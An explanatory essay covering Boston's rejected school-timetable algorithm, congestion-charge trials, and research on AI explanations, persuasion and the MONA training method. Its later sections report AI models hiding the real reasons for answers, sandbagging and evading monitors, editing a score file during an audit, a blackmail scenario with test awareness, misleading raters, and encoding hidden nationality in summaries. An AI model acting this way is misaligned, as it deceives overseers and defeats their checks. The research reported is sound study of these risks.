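Boston Public Schools consulted people before it proposed anything. In its presentation *Adjusting School Start Times* (15 November 2017), the district said it had engaged about 20,000 people, though roughly half of these were website views. It had also surveyed 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. People asked for later high-school starts, fewer late finishes for young children and no special treatment for favoured schools. The program pursued similar goals.

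In the survey, parents liked start times between 8:00 and 8:30 best, but a considerable minority preferred 9:30. At one large elementary school, every possible start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. One parent told officials they would be "an equal opportunity offender" whatever time they chose.

On 6 December, the school committee unanimously approved the new policy, which set out principles such as later starts for teenagers. The district then published the timetable, and families could look up what the principles meant for their own school. About 200 opponents came to a committee meeting the following week, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Nearly 9,000 people signed an online petition.

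Superintendent Tommy Chang wrote to families on 15 December that the policy was sound but that he would not settle the times until mid-January. The district scheduled ten public meetings for the next four working days. On 22 December, Chang withdrew the timetable. He wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", in a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*.

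### Did parents misunderstand, or did they lose out?

Ito first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article against the plan. After the MIT researchers explained their work to him, he changed his mind and came to believe that people would have agreed the new timetable was better on the whole if they had understood what the program was designed to achieve.

The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) gives this view some support, reporting that few parents had realised that later high schools would mean earlier elementary schools. But these parents were unaware of the plan's consequences, and people at the consultation meetings already shared many of its aims. The five city councillors who wrote to the district in December welcomed the later high-school starts but objected to the burden this would put on young children, so they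 understood the trade-off and rejected it.

People may have been unable to say what they thought of that trade until they saw a timetable. A Boston parent who told the district in October that teenagers need more sleep had not agreed to wake a six-year-old before dawn. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer observe a similar problem with school zones in San Francisco, where people often struggle to state their preferences before seeing workable options.

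The simplest alternative to Ito's account is that parents understood the timetable and were worse off under it. K-12 Dive quotes Bertsimas: "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." Ito himself doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. He describes a photograph of the protesters in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up about 15% of the school population.

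Civil rights groups also opposed the plan, so the revolt did not come only from well-off families defending an advantage. The Boston branch of the NAACP, the country's best-known Black civil rights organisation, called it "shameful", and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice opposed it too. They argued that parents of colour, who more often had low-paid jobs with fixed hours, would find it harder to collect a child at 1:15 or 1:55 and to pay for care afterwards. Johannah Haney, a Boston parent and writer, pointed out that after-school care for two children at one YMCA already cost over $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

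The district's analysis had found no link between the time changes and race or income. Both sides could be right, because the same change can be much harder on some families than on others. Suppose two children who used to finish at 4:10 would now finish at 1:55. One has a parent who works from home and can rearrange the day. The other's parent works a shift until five and has to buy another two and a quarter hours of care, which at $12 an hour comes to $27 a day. An analysis that compares only start times would treat the two families as equally affected.

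The civil rights groups did not speak for every poor family, however. Response rates to the district's survey were lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, so officials knew less about what those pupils' families wanted. Satisfied families also had little reason to protest. When Chang withdrew the plan, the teachers' union welcomed the decision but noted that many families had been happy about the later high-school starts, and that schools running from 9:30 until after 4:10 would be disappointed.

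### A cost that the program left out

The NAACP's objection points to a flaw in the design. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* reports that the proposed changes did not account for whether parents could get to work on time or manage several children's timetables. A program does not count moving a school's start time by two hours as worse than moving it by ten minutes unless its designers build that in.

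Ito says the researchers could have added limits to the program to prevent extreme results, such as school days ending at 1:30. Wu wanted a rule that no school's schedule should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, which is easy to write as a constraint.

*Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) goes further and counts each school's change in start time, in minutes, as a harm. Its method first makes the largest change as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Suppose a district has three schools, and one timetable moves them by 120, 10 and 10 minutes while another moves each by 60. The first has the smaller total, 140 minutes against 180, but the method would choose the second because no school moves by more than an hour. The researchers tested the method on random variations of data from a real district, so the tests could not show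 how parents would react. The method also still treats a minute as equally harmful to every family, an assumption the NAACP disputed.

The old timetable was unfair, so a plan that limited disruption by staying closer to it would have kept more of that unfairness. The Regulatory Review accepts this, and argues that people might have chosen more stability and less equity if they could have tried out different versions of the plan before its release. It also faults the process for giving unhappy families no way to ask for an adjustment or see how that adjustment would affect everyone else. Such a procedure would go beyond a legal duty to give reasons, because a family's objection could change the result.

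Between the vote and the withdrawal, parents could do little except try to stop the whole plan. A process for objections might have separated the 17 schools with the largest changes from the many schools with smaller ones. Such a process would have been difficult, because changing one school's hours affects other schools' buses, but the program could recalculate the costs in about half an hour.

The omission of disruption explains more of the evidence than Ito's account does. It fits Chang's apology, Wu's demand for a limit and the opposition from groups whose members the plan was supposed to help. The lack of a way to raise objections helps explain why Boston rejected the whole plan over a flaw that the researchers might have reduced. Nobody knows whether people would have accepted a less disruptive timetable, since some families would still have lost good start times.

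Dislike of algorithms cannot have been the main cause, despite the signs. The district had already been using bus routes redesigned by the same MIT team since autumn 2017. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the new routes took 50 buses off the road and saved almost $5 million a year, while the average pupil's ride stayed at around 23 minutes. MuckRock reports that the district estimated the saving at $3 million to $5 million, and that it is hard to measure exactly because other transport costs were rising. Most parents could understand the routing program no better than the timetable program, but the new routes required much less of them.

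The district had also been cautious with the routes. The program's plan could manage with 530 buses instead of 650, but the district removed only 50 in the first year to make the change easier. It took no similar first step with the timetable.

### The same researchers in San Francisco

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue, one of the three researchers, for help with its own start times. According to UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, his team changed its approach after Boston, looking for timetables that were good enough instead of the best one and using a simpler estimate of bus costs. The program could then produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with half an hour in Boston. District officials ticked the conditions they cared about in a spreadsheet and saw which options remained.

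The district chose start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30 and introduced them at all 133 schools in 2021. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, reports savings of over $5 million a year. In a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, also reported in the paper, a majority of the elementary-school parents and staff who answered seem to have approved of the new times.

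In *Surprise?*, a student's analysis of 6,304 responses, Patel (2023) found a mean satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. African American respondents averaged 2.98. Parents whose school got their first choice of time averaged 4.09, those who got their second choice 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. People's opinion of the timetable seems to have depended heavily on how it affected them, and this is what we would expect if Boston's parents rejected it simply because they lost out.

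San Francisco was also an easier place to make the change. A state law required later starts for teenagers, so some schools could not keep their old times. The pandemic had already moved classes online and upset families' routines, so the change disrupted them less. The new tools may well have helped officials, but the outcome doesn't show how much of the calm was due to them.

### Stockholm tries the charge first

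Stockholm's charge looked like a bad deal to most residents. Drivers would pay 10 to 20 kronor (about one to two euros) each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. Someone who assumes that everyone else will keep driving will expect to pay the charge and still sit in the same queue. Voters in the earlier experiment made the same mistake about how others would respond.

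The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Traffic across the ring fell by roughly a fifth, and queues shrank by more than that, because a road near its limit clears quickly once some cars have gone. When the city switched off the charge, most of the traffic came back. The fall and return together were better evidence that the charge had reduced traffic than the fall alone, since a rise in petrol prices or a weak economy would not have ended on the same day as the trial.

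Residents of the city voted on 17 September, after experiencing the roads with the charge and then without it. About 53% of those who chose yes or no voted to keep it. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and most rejected the charge. Many people there drove into the city but could not vote in its referendum. A new national government brought the charge back permanently in August 2007 and promised to spend the revenue on roads.

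Support for the Stockholm charge was about a third shortly before the trial and rose to around half during it. *The Stockholm congestion charges – 5 years on* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports support of around 70% by 2011. The fall in traffic had also lasted, so people were not just remembering an early improvement.

Unlike Stockholm, Edinburgh held its vote before residents had tried the road charge. In February 2005, about three quarters of voters rejected it. The schemes and cities differed in many ways, so the comparison does not prove that a trial would have changed Edinburgh's result.

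### Why opinion moved

Residents may have changed their minds because the charge worked. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues attribute the change partly to this and partly to people's environmental and political attitudes. Drivers who had expected the queues to stay the same could see that they were shorter, and people who had feared chaos on the underground could see whether it had happened.

People may also have grown used to paying. Support also rose in the Swedish city of Gothenburg after it introduced a charge in 2013. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016), the same researchers, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, found that changes in self-interest, beliefs about the charge's effects and related political attitudes could not explain the rise. They concluded that the most likely cause was status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever arrangement is already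 in place, which now included the charge.

Forgetting seems to have helped as well, because people who do not remember opposing a measure have no old position to defend. In a 2012 talk, *How to solve traffic jams*, Jonas Eliasson, who had worked on the Stockholm scheme, described asking residents whether they had changed their minds about the charge. More than half believed they had liked it all along.

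These causes matter to anyone who uses a trial to test a policy. Support for a charge is evidence that it works if people support it because they have seen the queues shrink, but people who have merely got used to a charge might have come to support a useless one too. In Boston, families were reluctant to give up an unfair and expensive timetable because they had built their days around it for decades. A trial therefore needs a measure of success that does not depend on opinion, such as Stockholm's traffic counts.

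### New York starts without a vote

In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, with a standard daytime price of $9 for a car. The state had approved the charge in 2019. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start at $15, and revived it at the lower price after that year's elections. New York held no trial period or referendum.

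The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's public transport and the charge, reported that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a reduction of some 27 million vehicles, or 73,000 a day. The charge also met its target of raising $500 million for public transport. The percentage reduction in traffic was about half of Stockholm's, but the two cities' prices, roads and public transport differ too much for a direct comparison.

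Opinion shifted in the same direction as in Stockholm. Before the charge began, Siena College polls found that more of the city's voters opposed it than supported it. By March 2025, 42% wanted to keep it and 35% wanted to end it. The questions were not identical, and many people had no firm view, but it seems that opinion can improve without a formal trial.

A trial also gives people a real chance to say no. Stockholm's charge stopped on a date set in advance, and keeping it required a new decision. In New York, opponents had to get rid of a charge that was already running. The federal government tried by withdrawing its approval in February 2025, but a judge blocked the attempt that May.

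### What a city can try and then undo

Stockholm's voters had lived with the road charge and could still reject it, whereas Boston's parents had only a forecast of how the new timetable would work. That difference probably mattered, but Stockholm's drivers also had more choice. They could pay two euros, take the underground or leave later, while Boston's parents could not pay to keep a 9:30 start. Shorter queues immediately helped many of the drivers who paid the charge, but the benefits of more sleep for teenagers would have come slowly, and often to other people's children.

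Boston could have tried its timetable for a year, but not at only a few schools, because schools share buses. The district could easily have restored the old start times, but a parent who had given up a job to collect a child at 1:15 might not have got the job back. A promise to reconsider in June would have been little comfort to that parent. Changing schools' start times by half an hour a year would have let the district stop early if families struggled.

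Some measures do harm that cancelling them cannot undo. A city that follows Forrester's advice and demolishes cheap housing cannot return the tenants to their homes if employers fail to arrive. Workers who save too little under a new pension rule find out at 65, when it is too late to make up the savings. A clinic that closes for a trial may lose its nurses to other hospitals and be unable to reopen. If fewer fire inspections lead to a fatal warehouse fire, restoring the inspections can only prevent later deaths.

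Other measures can be reversed, but people respond to them differently when they know the change is temporary. A firm will not move its factory for a tax break that expires in a year, so a one-year trial could make a good tax rule look useless. A short trial could also make a bad rule look safe, since few companies will pay an accountant to find a loophole that is about to close. Stockholm's charge avoided most of this problem because drivers could respond on the first morning and return to their old habits the day it ended.

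## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

AlphaZero and Boston's timetable program could not argue for what they proposed, so people had to work out the reasons themselves. If a councillor asks a language model which of two clinics her city should close, however, it will name one, give reasons and answer her objections. She still needs to know whether those reasons produced the recommendation, and whether she would have accepted a bad closure if the model had defended it just as fluently.

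### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It helps the model reach an answer, because each written step becomes material for the next, and it gives an overseer something to read. But the overseer learns how the model reached its answer only if the text is faithful, and reading the text alone won't show whether it is. Researchers therefore plant a hint:

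1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to C, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint has probably changed its answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose a user's remark leads a model to answer C instead of B to a question about cells, and its reasoning argues for C entirely from biology. Even if the biology is right, the reasoning is unfaithful because it omits the remark that changed the answer.

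Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a test in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so the fact that an explanation is long and looks thorough is no sign that it is faithful. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness a little, but the improvement levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

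Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the reasoning mentioned influential hints about the user's beliefs only 53.9% of the time. An official who reveals which clinic he would like to close may therefore get an argument for closing it that doesn't mention his preference.

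These rates depend on how the answers are classified. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, and members of the public often see only the answer.

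A planted hint is artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. One sign is giving the same answer to opposite questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked if clinic A is busier than clinic B, citing patient numbers, and yes again when asked if B is busier than A, citing waiting times. Something other than the cited evidence must have determined at least one of the answers. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

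A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful and still help a monitor detect harmful influences. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor would have caught most of the harmful influences, but would have been badly misled if they wanted a full account of each answer.

### A model whose reasoning is harder to monitor

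Even this partial view may not last. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, as Gizmodo noted when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less useful for detecting what it is doing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

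OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Astra's design worried some outside experts more than its test results did. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. The experts told Fortune (2026) that this had not necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. But they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged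 OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. For now, a city that gets used to reading one model's reasoning can't assume it will be able to read the next model's.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its reasoning with what happens inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Single neurons in the model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute network from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer, then suppressed some of those features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as they expected from the tracing.

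To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, which is correct. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Its explanations imitate those that people wrote in its training text, while its method of adding developed because it produced right answers, and nothing made the two match. Other models don't use the schoolbook method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral. They propose that the models add by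 combining positions on the spiral, somewhat like adding hours on a clock face.

The schoolbook account correctly proves that 36 + 59 is 95, but it gives the wrong idea of when the model would fail. Someone who believed it would trust the model most on sums that need no carrying, such as 31 + 42. If the rough estimate for that sum came out at 80 instead of 73, though, the model would output 83, the closest number to 80 that ends in 3.

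In another test, the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and the model cannot calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to get 4. The correct value is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to fit. On a problem it could solve, which needed the square root of 0.64, it got the right result whatever the user suggested.

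A budget forecast could go wrong in the same way. If a minister tells a model that a reform should save 40 million, the model might choose an assumption about take-up that produces that figure. Each line of the calculation would follow from the one before, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that the total had come first.

### What the internals can reveal

Tracing features is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from it for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published their successes, and in these they had usually started with a clear guess about what they would find. Even the published findings capture only a small part of what the model does.

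A newer method is simpler to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal state into a list of words. At each layer ℓ and each position t in a text, the model holds a long list of numbers, h(ℓ, t). The researchers measured how a small change to these numbers alters the numbers in the final layer, from which the model picks its words, at the same position and every later position t′. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

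J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Multiplying the model's current numbers by J(ℓ) and converting the result into words, as the model's last step would, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write at some point, though it may never write them. Averaging over many texts matters because a change might favour a word in a single text by accident.

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it shows up partway through in the lens used to read the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The pattern was therefore part of how the model got its answer.

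The lens has also exposed things that a model's output did not mention. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The model never did, but while it was still reading the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns behind such words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. A ministry that tests a system on invented policy problems should therefore consider that it may behave differently on real ones.

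Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a publicly available model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). But the lens can only find concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and the patterns it finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Dehaene and Naccache, who study consciousness in the brain, point out that people invent explanations for what they do automatically. They suspect a similar gap between explanation and process in language models, citing the addition example. If they are right, the lens mainly shows what a model could have reported anyway and misses much of its automatic processing.

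The lens also gives only a list of words, without the reasoning that connects them. If a model recommends closing a clinic for patient safety and the lens shows "heating" and "cost", an auditor has good reason to ask about the heating bill. But the words don't show whether cost counted for or against closure, and their absence wouldn't prove that cost played no part. The auditor would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which a city doesn't normally have when it uses a company's model over the internet.

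Even a completely faithful explanation can describe a mistake, as the asthma rule did.

### AI against champion debaters

People can find an argument convincing without knowing whether it is correct or gives the real reasons behind it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people argue for policies. In three of the experiments, 4,055 people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

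| Who argued for the policy | Average shift, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had picked the policies they expected to argue for best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

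The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Whether the claims were true made little difference. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. How strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some AI systems were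 more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, tested the link between claims and persuasion. Its researchers randomly assigned the instructions that told the AI how to persuade, then compared how many claims each instruction produced with how far opinions moved. Random assignment matters because curious, open-minded people might both draw more claims out of an AI and change their minds more easily. The later paper reports that telling the AI to provide information worked best, and its AI persuaders used that instruction on policy questions.

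In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for several years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The shifts in people's policy opinions faded too. Among people the researchers contacted again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A council that uses an AI to build support for a new parking scheme might win the vote in March and find most of that support gone when the scheme starts in January. The vote would still stand, so brief persuasion can have lasting consequences.

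The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and a resident might well give more weight to what a neighbour says. An official deciding on a policy has more than 14 minutes and can ask colleagues to check the facts.

### Rewarding answers that people approve of

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade, but a developer can train a model to be persuasive without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second system learns to predict those ratings, and the model receives a reward for answers that the second system predicts people will rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the model receives the same reward for either.

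*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this effect in question answering and programming. Training on an imperfect reward taught models to exploit raters' weaknesses and convince them of wrong answers. The researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. The models had not been rewarded for explaining themselves well, so their explanations were often unconvincing and people marked the answers as "unsure". A system that learned only from results, as AlphaZero did, might therefore propose excellent policies and defend them badly, while one that learned from approval might argue convincingly for bad policies.

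Anthropic later studied an extreme case by training a model to give answers that a flawed grading system would rate highly. The supposed flaws included higher ratings for recipes with chocolate and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws, so its stated reasons would not reveal them. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the grader's biases and was active in all 100 conversations they tested. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add a verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, unlike an auditor of a real policy system.

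### How much agreement is worth

The invented system described earlier makes 1,000 proposals, of which 600 are good. At first sight, people accept 540 of the good proposals and 120 of the bad ones. Now suppose that the system also produces an argument for every proposal, and that these arguments reverse half of people's correct rejections and half of their mistaken ones.

| | First impressions | After the arguments |
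|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 540 | 570 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 120 | 260 |
| Share of accepted proposals that are good | 82% | 69% |

People now agree with the system more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a proposal is good. The arguments led people to accept 30 good measures and 140 bad ones that they had first rejected. If a bad measure does as much harm as a good one does good, the arguments help on balance only if the share of mistaken rejections they overturn is more than about 4.7 times the share of correct ones (280 / 60).

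Nobody has measured that ratio for real policies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, everyone argued in favour of the proposals, so the results can't show whether bad policies are harder to argue for. But true and false claims were about equally persuasive, and the researchers cite other experiments in which AI systems talked people into and out of believing conspiracy theories. A ratio of five to one seems optimistic for people who don't check what they read.

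Agreeing with a policy also doesn't show that someone understands it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had to use them on new puzzles to show they had learned something. A councillor who has just heard 37 claims about a road scheme may feel well informed, but she would feel equally well informed if the claims were false. She could test her understanding by closing the conversation and writing down what the scheme would do if petrol prices doubled or a nearby bridge closed. If she can't, she doesn't yet understand the scheme, even if she agrees with it.

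### Which policy claims people can check

This need not matter if people check the argument instead of judging it by how convincing it seems. An argument with true steps that lead to its conclusion is sound no matter what produced it. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 does not describe how the model got 95, but it proves that 95 is right. Checking the invented cosine with a calculator would show that it is wrong, even if nobody knew that the model had worked backwards. Developers can also train models to write arguments that are easier to check.

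Young describes a method that guarantees, for some questions, that the written steps produced the answer. The model turns the question into a short computer program, and running the program gives the answer. A tax office could use this method to calculate what a family would owe under new rules. It would not help decide whether the rules are fair, because nobody can turn that question into a program without first deciding what fairness means.

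Most arguments for a policy mix claims of both sorts. Suppose a model recommends doubling the parking charge on a shopping street in order to bring the shops more customers:

| Step in the argument | How well people can check it |
|---|---|
| The same cars fill 50 of the 80 spaces all day. | Well, by counting them |
| If 20 of those cars leave and each space then serves six shoppers a day, 120 more shoppers can park. | Well, as arithmetic, though six is an estimate |
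| Doubling the charge will make 20 of the cars leave. | Partly, from a trial or from other towns |
| No cheaper measure would free as many spaces. | Poorly, because someone has to think of the alternatives |
| The extra trade justifies the cost to commuters. | Not as a fact, because it depends on what people value |

The shopkeepers could confirm the count and the multiplication in a day, but the recommendation depends just as much on how drivers will respond. Voters in the laboratory experiments got this kind of prediction wrong, and a fluent explanation can't show that the prediction is right.

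Checking also takes time. At five minutes per claim, verifying the 37 claims from one 14-minute conversation would take about three hours. A single resident won't do that, but a council can publish the argument and let its opponents divide the work. Software can help too. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to identify the claims in their conversations and check them against the web.

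Even if the council checked every claim in the memo on the clinic's safety, it would miss what the memo left out, such as the heating bill. A faithful explanation would be most valuable here because it would show the council which consideration to examine. Without one, the council can borrow the planted-hint method and change one fact at a time. It could tell the system that the safety problems are solved and ask again, then repeat the test with the heating bill solved instead. If the system still recommends closure in the first case but not in the second, the council should be discussing the heating bill.

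## Training AI to propose only what overseers can judge

Developers can act before a council has a persuasive memo to check, by training a system so that it rarely learns to recommend things its overseers can't judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method for doing this. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", meaning that the training is short-sighted and an overseer supplies the foresight.

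### Two ways to reward a step

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with whatever follows it. A chess move that gives up a queen earns a high value if the program goes on to win. If r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step, ordinary training looks for the action that maximises the average of

r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T).

Many systems also give later rewards a little less weight. MONA drops every term after the first and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

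r(t) + A(t).

Here A(t) is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the action's results, of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. A system trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer at the time.

In an invented example, an AI system manages a town's traffic in two steps and earns a point for every minute it cuts from the average measured journey. Closing one street adds two minutes at first, but then lets the system retime the lights and cut ten minutes. The system could also move the traffic counters off the side streets. The roadworks for this would add two minutes at first, but the system could then send cars down the side streets, where nobody would measure the delay. The average measured journey would then fall by ten minutes, even though actual journeys would take longer.

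| First step | Result now | Result later | Total under ordinary training | Overseer's estimate of later result | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Close the street | −2 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Move the counters | −2 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Under ordinary training, the system finds both the closure and the counter trick, and they earn the same reward. The overseer in the table sees no point in either and expects the usual three minutes, so MONA teaches the system to change nothing. If a traffic engineer foresees what the closure does for the lights, the estimate rises to 10, the closure scores 8 and the system learns it. An engineer who understood why the counters were being moved would lower the score for that trick.

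The method fails if the overseer can forecast the score but not how it comes about. An overseer who considered only what the counters would show next month would give both plans a 10. Filan (2025) raised this problem in a podcast interview with the MONA researcher David Lindner. Lindner agreed that such an overseer would do worse than one who knew less or more, but thought the situation unlikely. He accepted that a prediction market could produce it, since some traders might foresee the high score and bet on it.

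### Nationality hidden in the tone of a summary

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on loan decisions. They generated applications with a biased answer key, which accepted every Welsh applicant and rejected every English one. Whether an applicant earned more than they spent matched the key only 70% of the time. The researchers wanted a model that ignored nationality:

1. A language model summarised the application, and a monitor (another language model) deducted points for any reference to nationality.
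2. The first model then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. It gained a point if it matched the key and lost one if it didn't.

A model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on the decision. After ordinary training, the model scored more than that, although the monitor deducted almost nothing. The tone of the summaries revealed nationality. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 mentioned "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an English teacher with the same figures mentioned "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score fell sharply.

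Under MONA, with the same monitor and answer key, the score settled at about 0.4 and swapping nationalities made no difference. MONA prevented the trick without anyone having to detect it. The reward for the decision no longer reached the step in which the model wrote the summary, so training never favoured a summary for its hidden message.

The model began to convey nationality in its summaries again when the researchers changed how they calculated approval. Instead of asking whether a summary looked sensible, they gave it to a fixed copy of the model and scored the resulting decision. Approval therefore has to depend on the overseer's view of a step, not on how the step turned out.

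Training with MONA makes it harder to judge strange measures by their results, as Stockholm did. A city can run a trial of anything a MONA-trained system proposes, but the system is unlikely to propose a street closure whose benefit nobody foresaw, so the city is unlikely to test one.

### How much performance the limit costs

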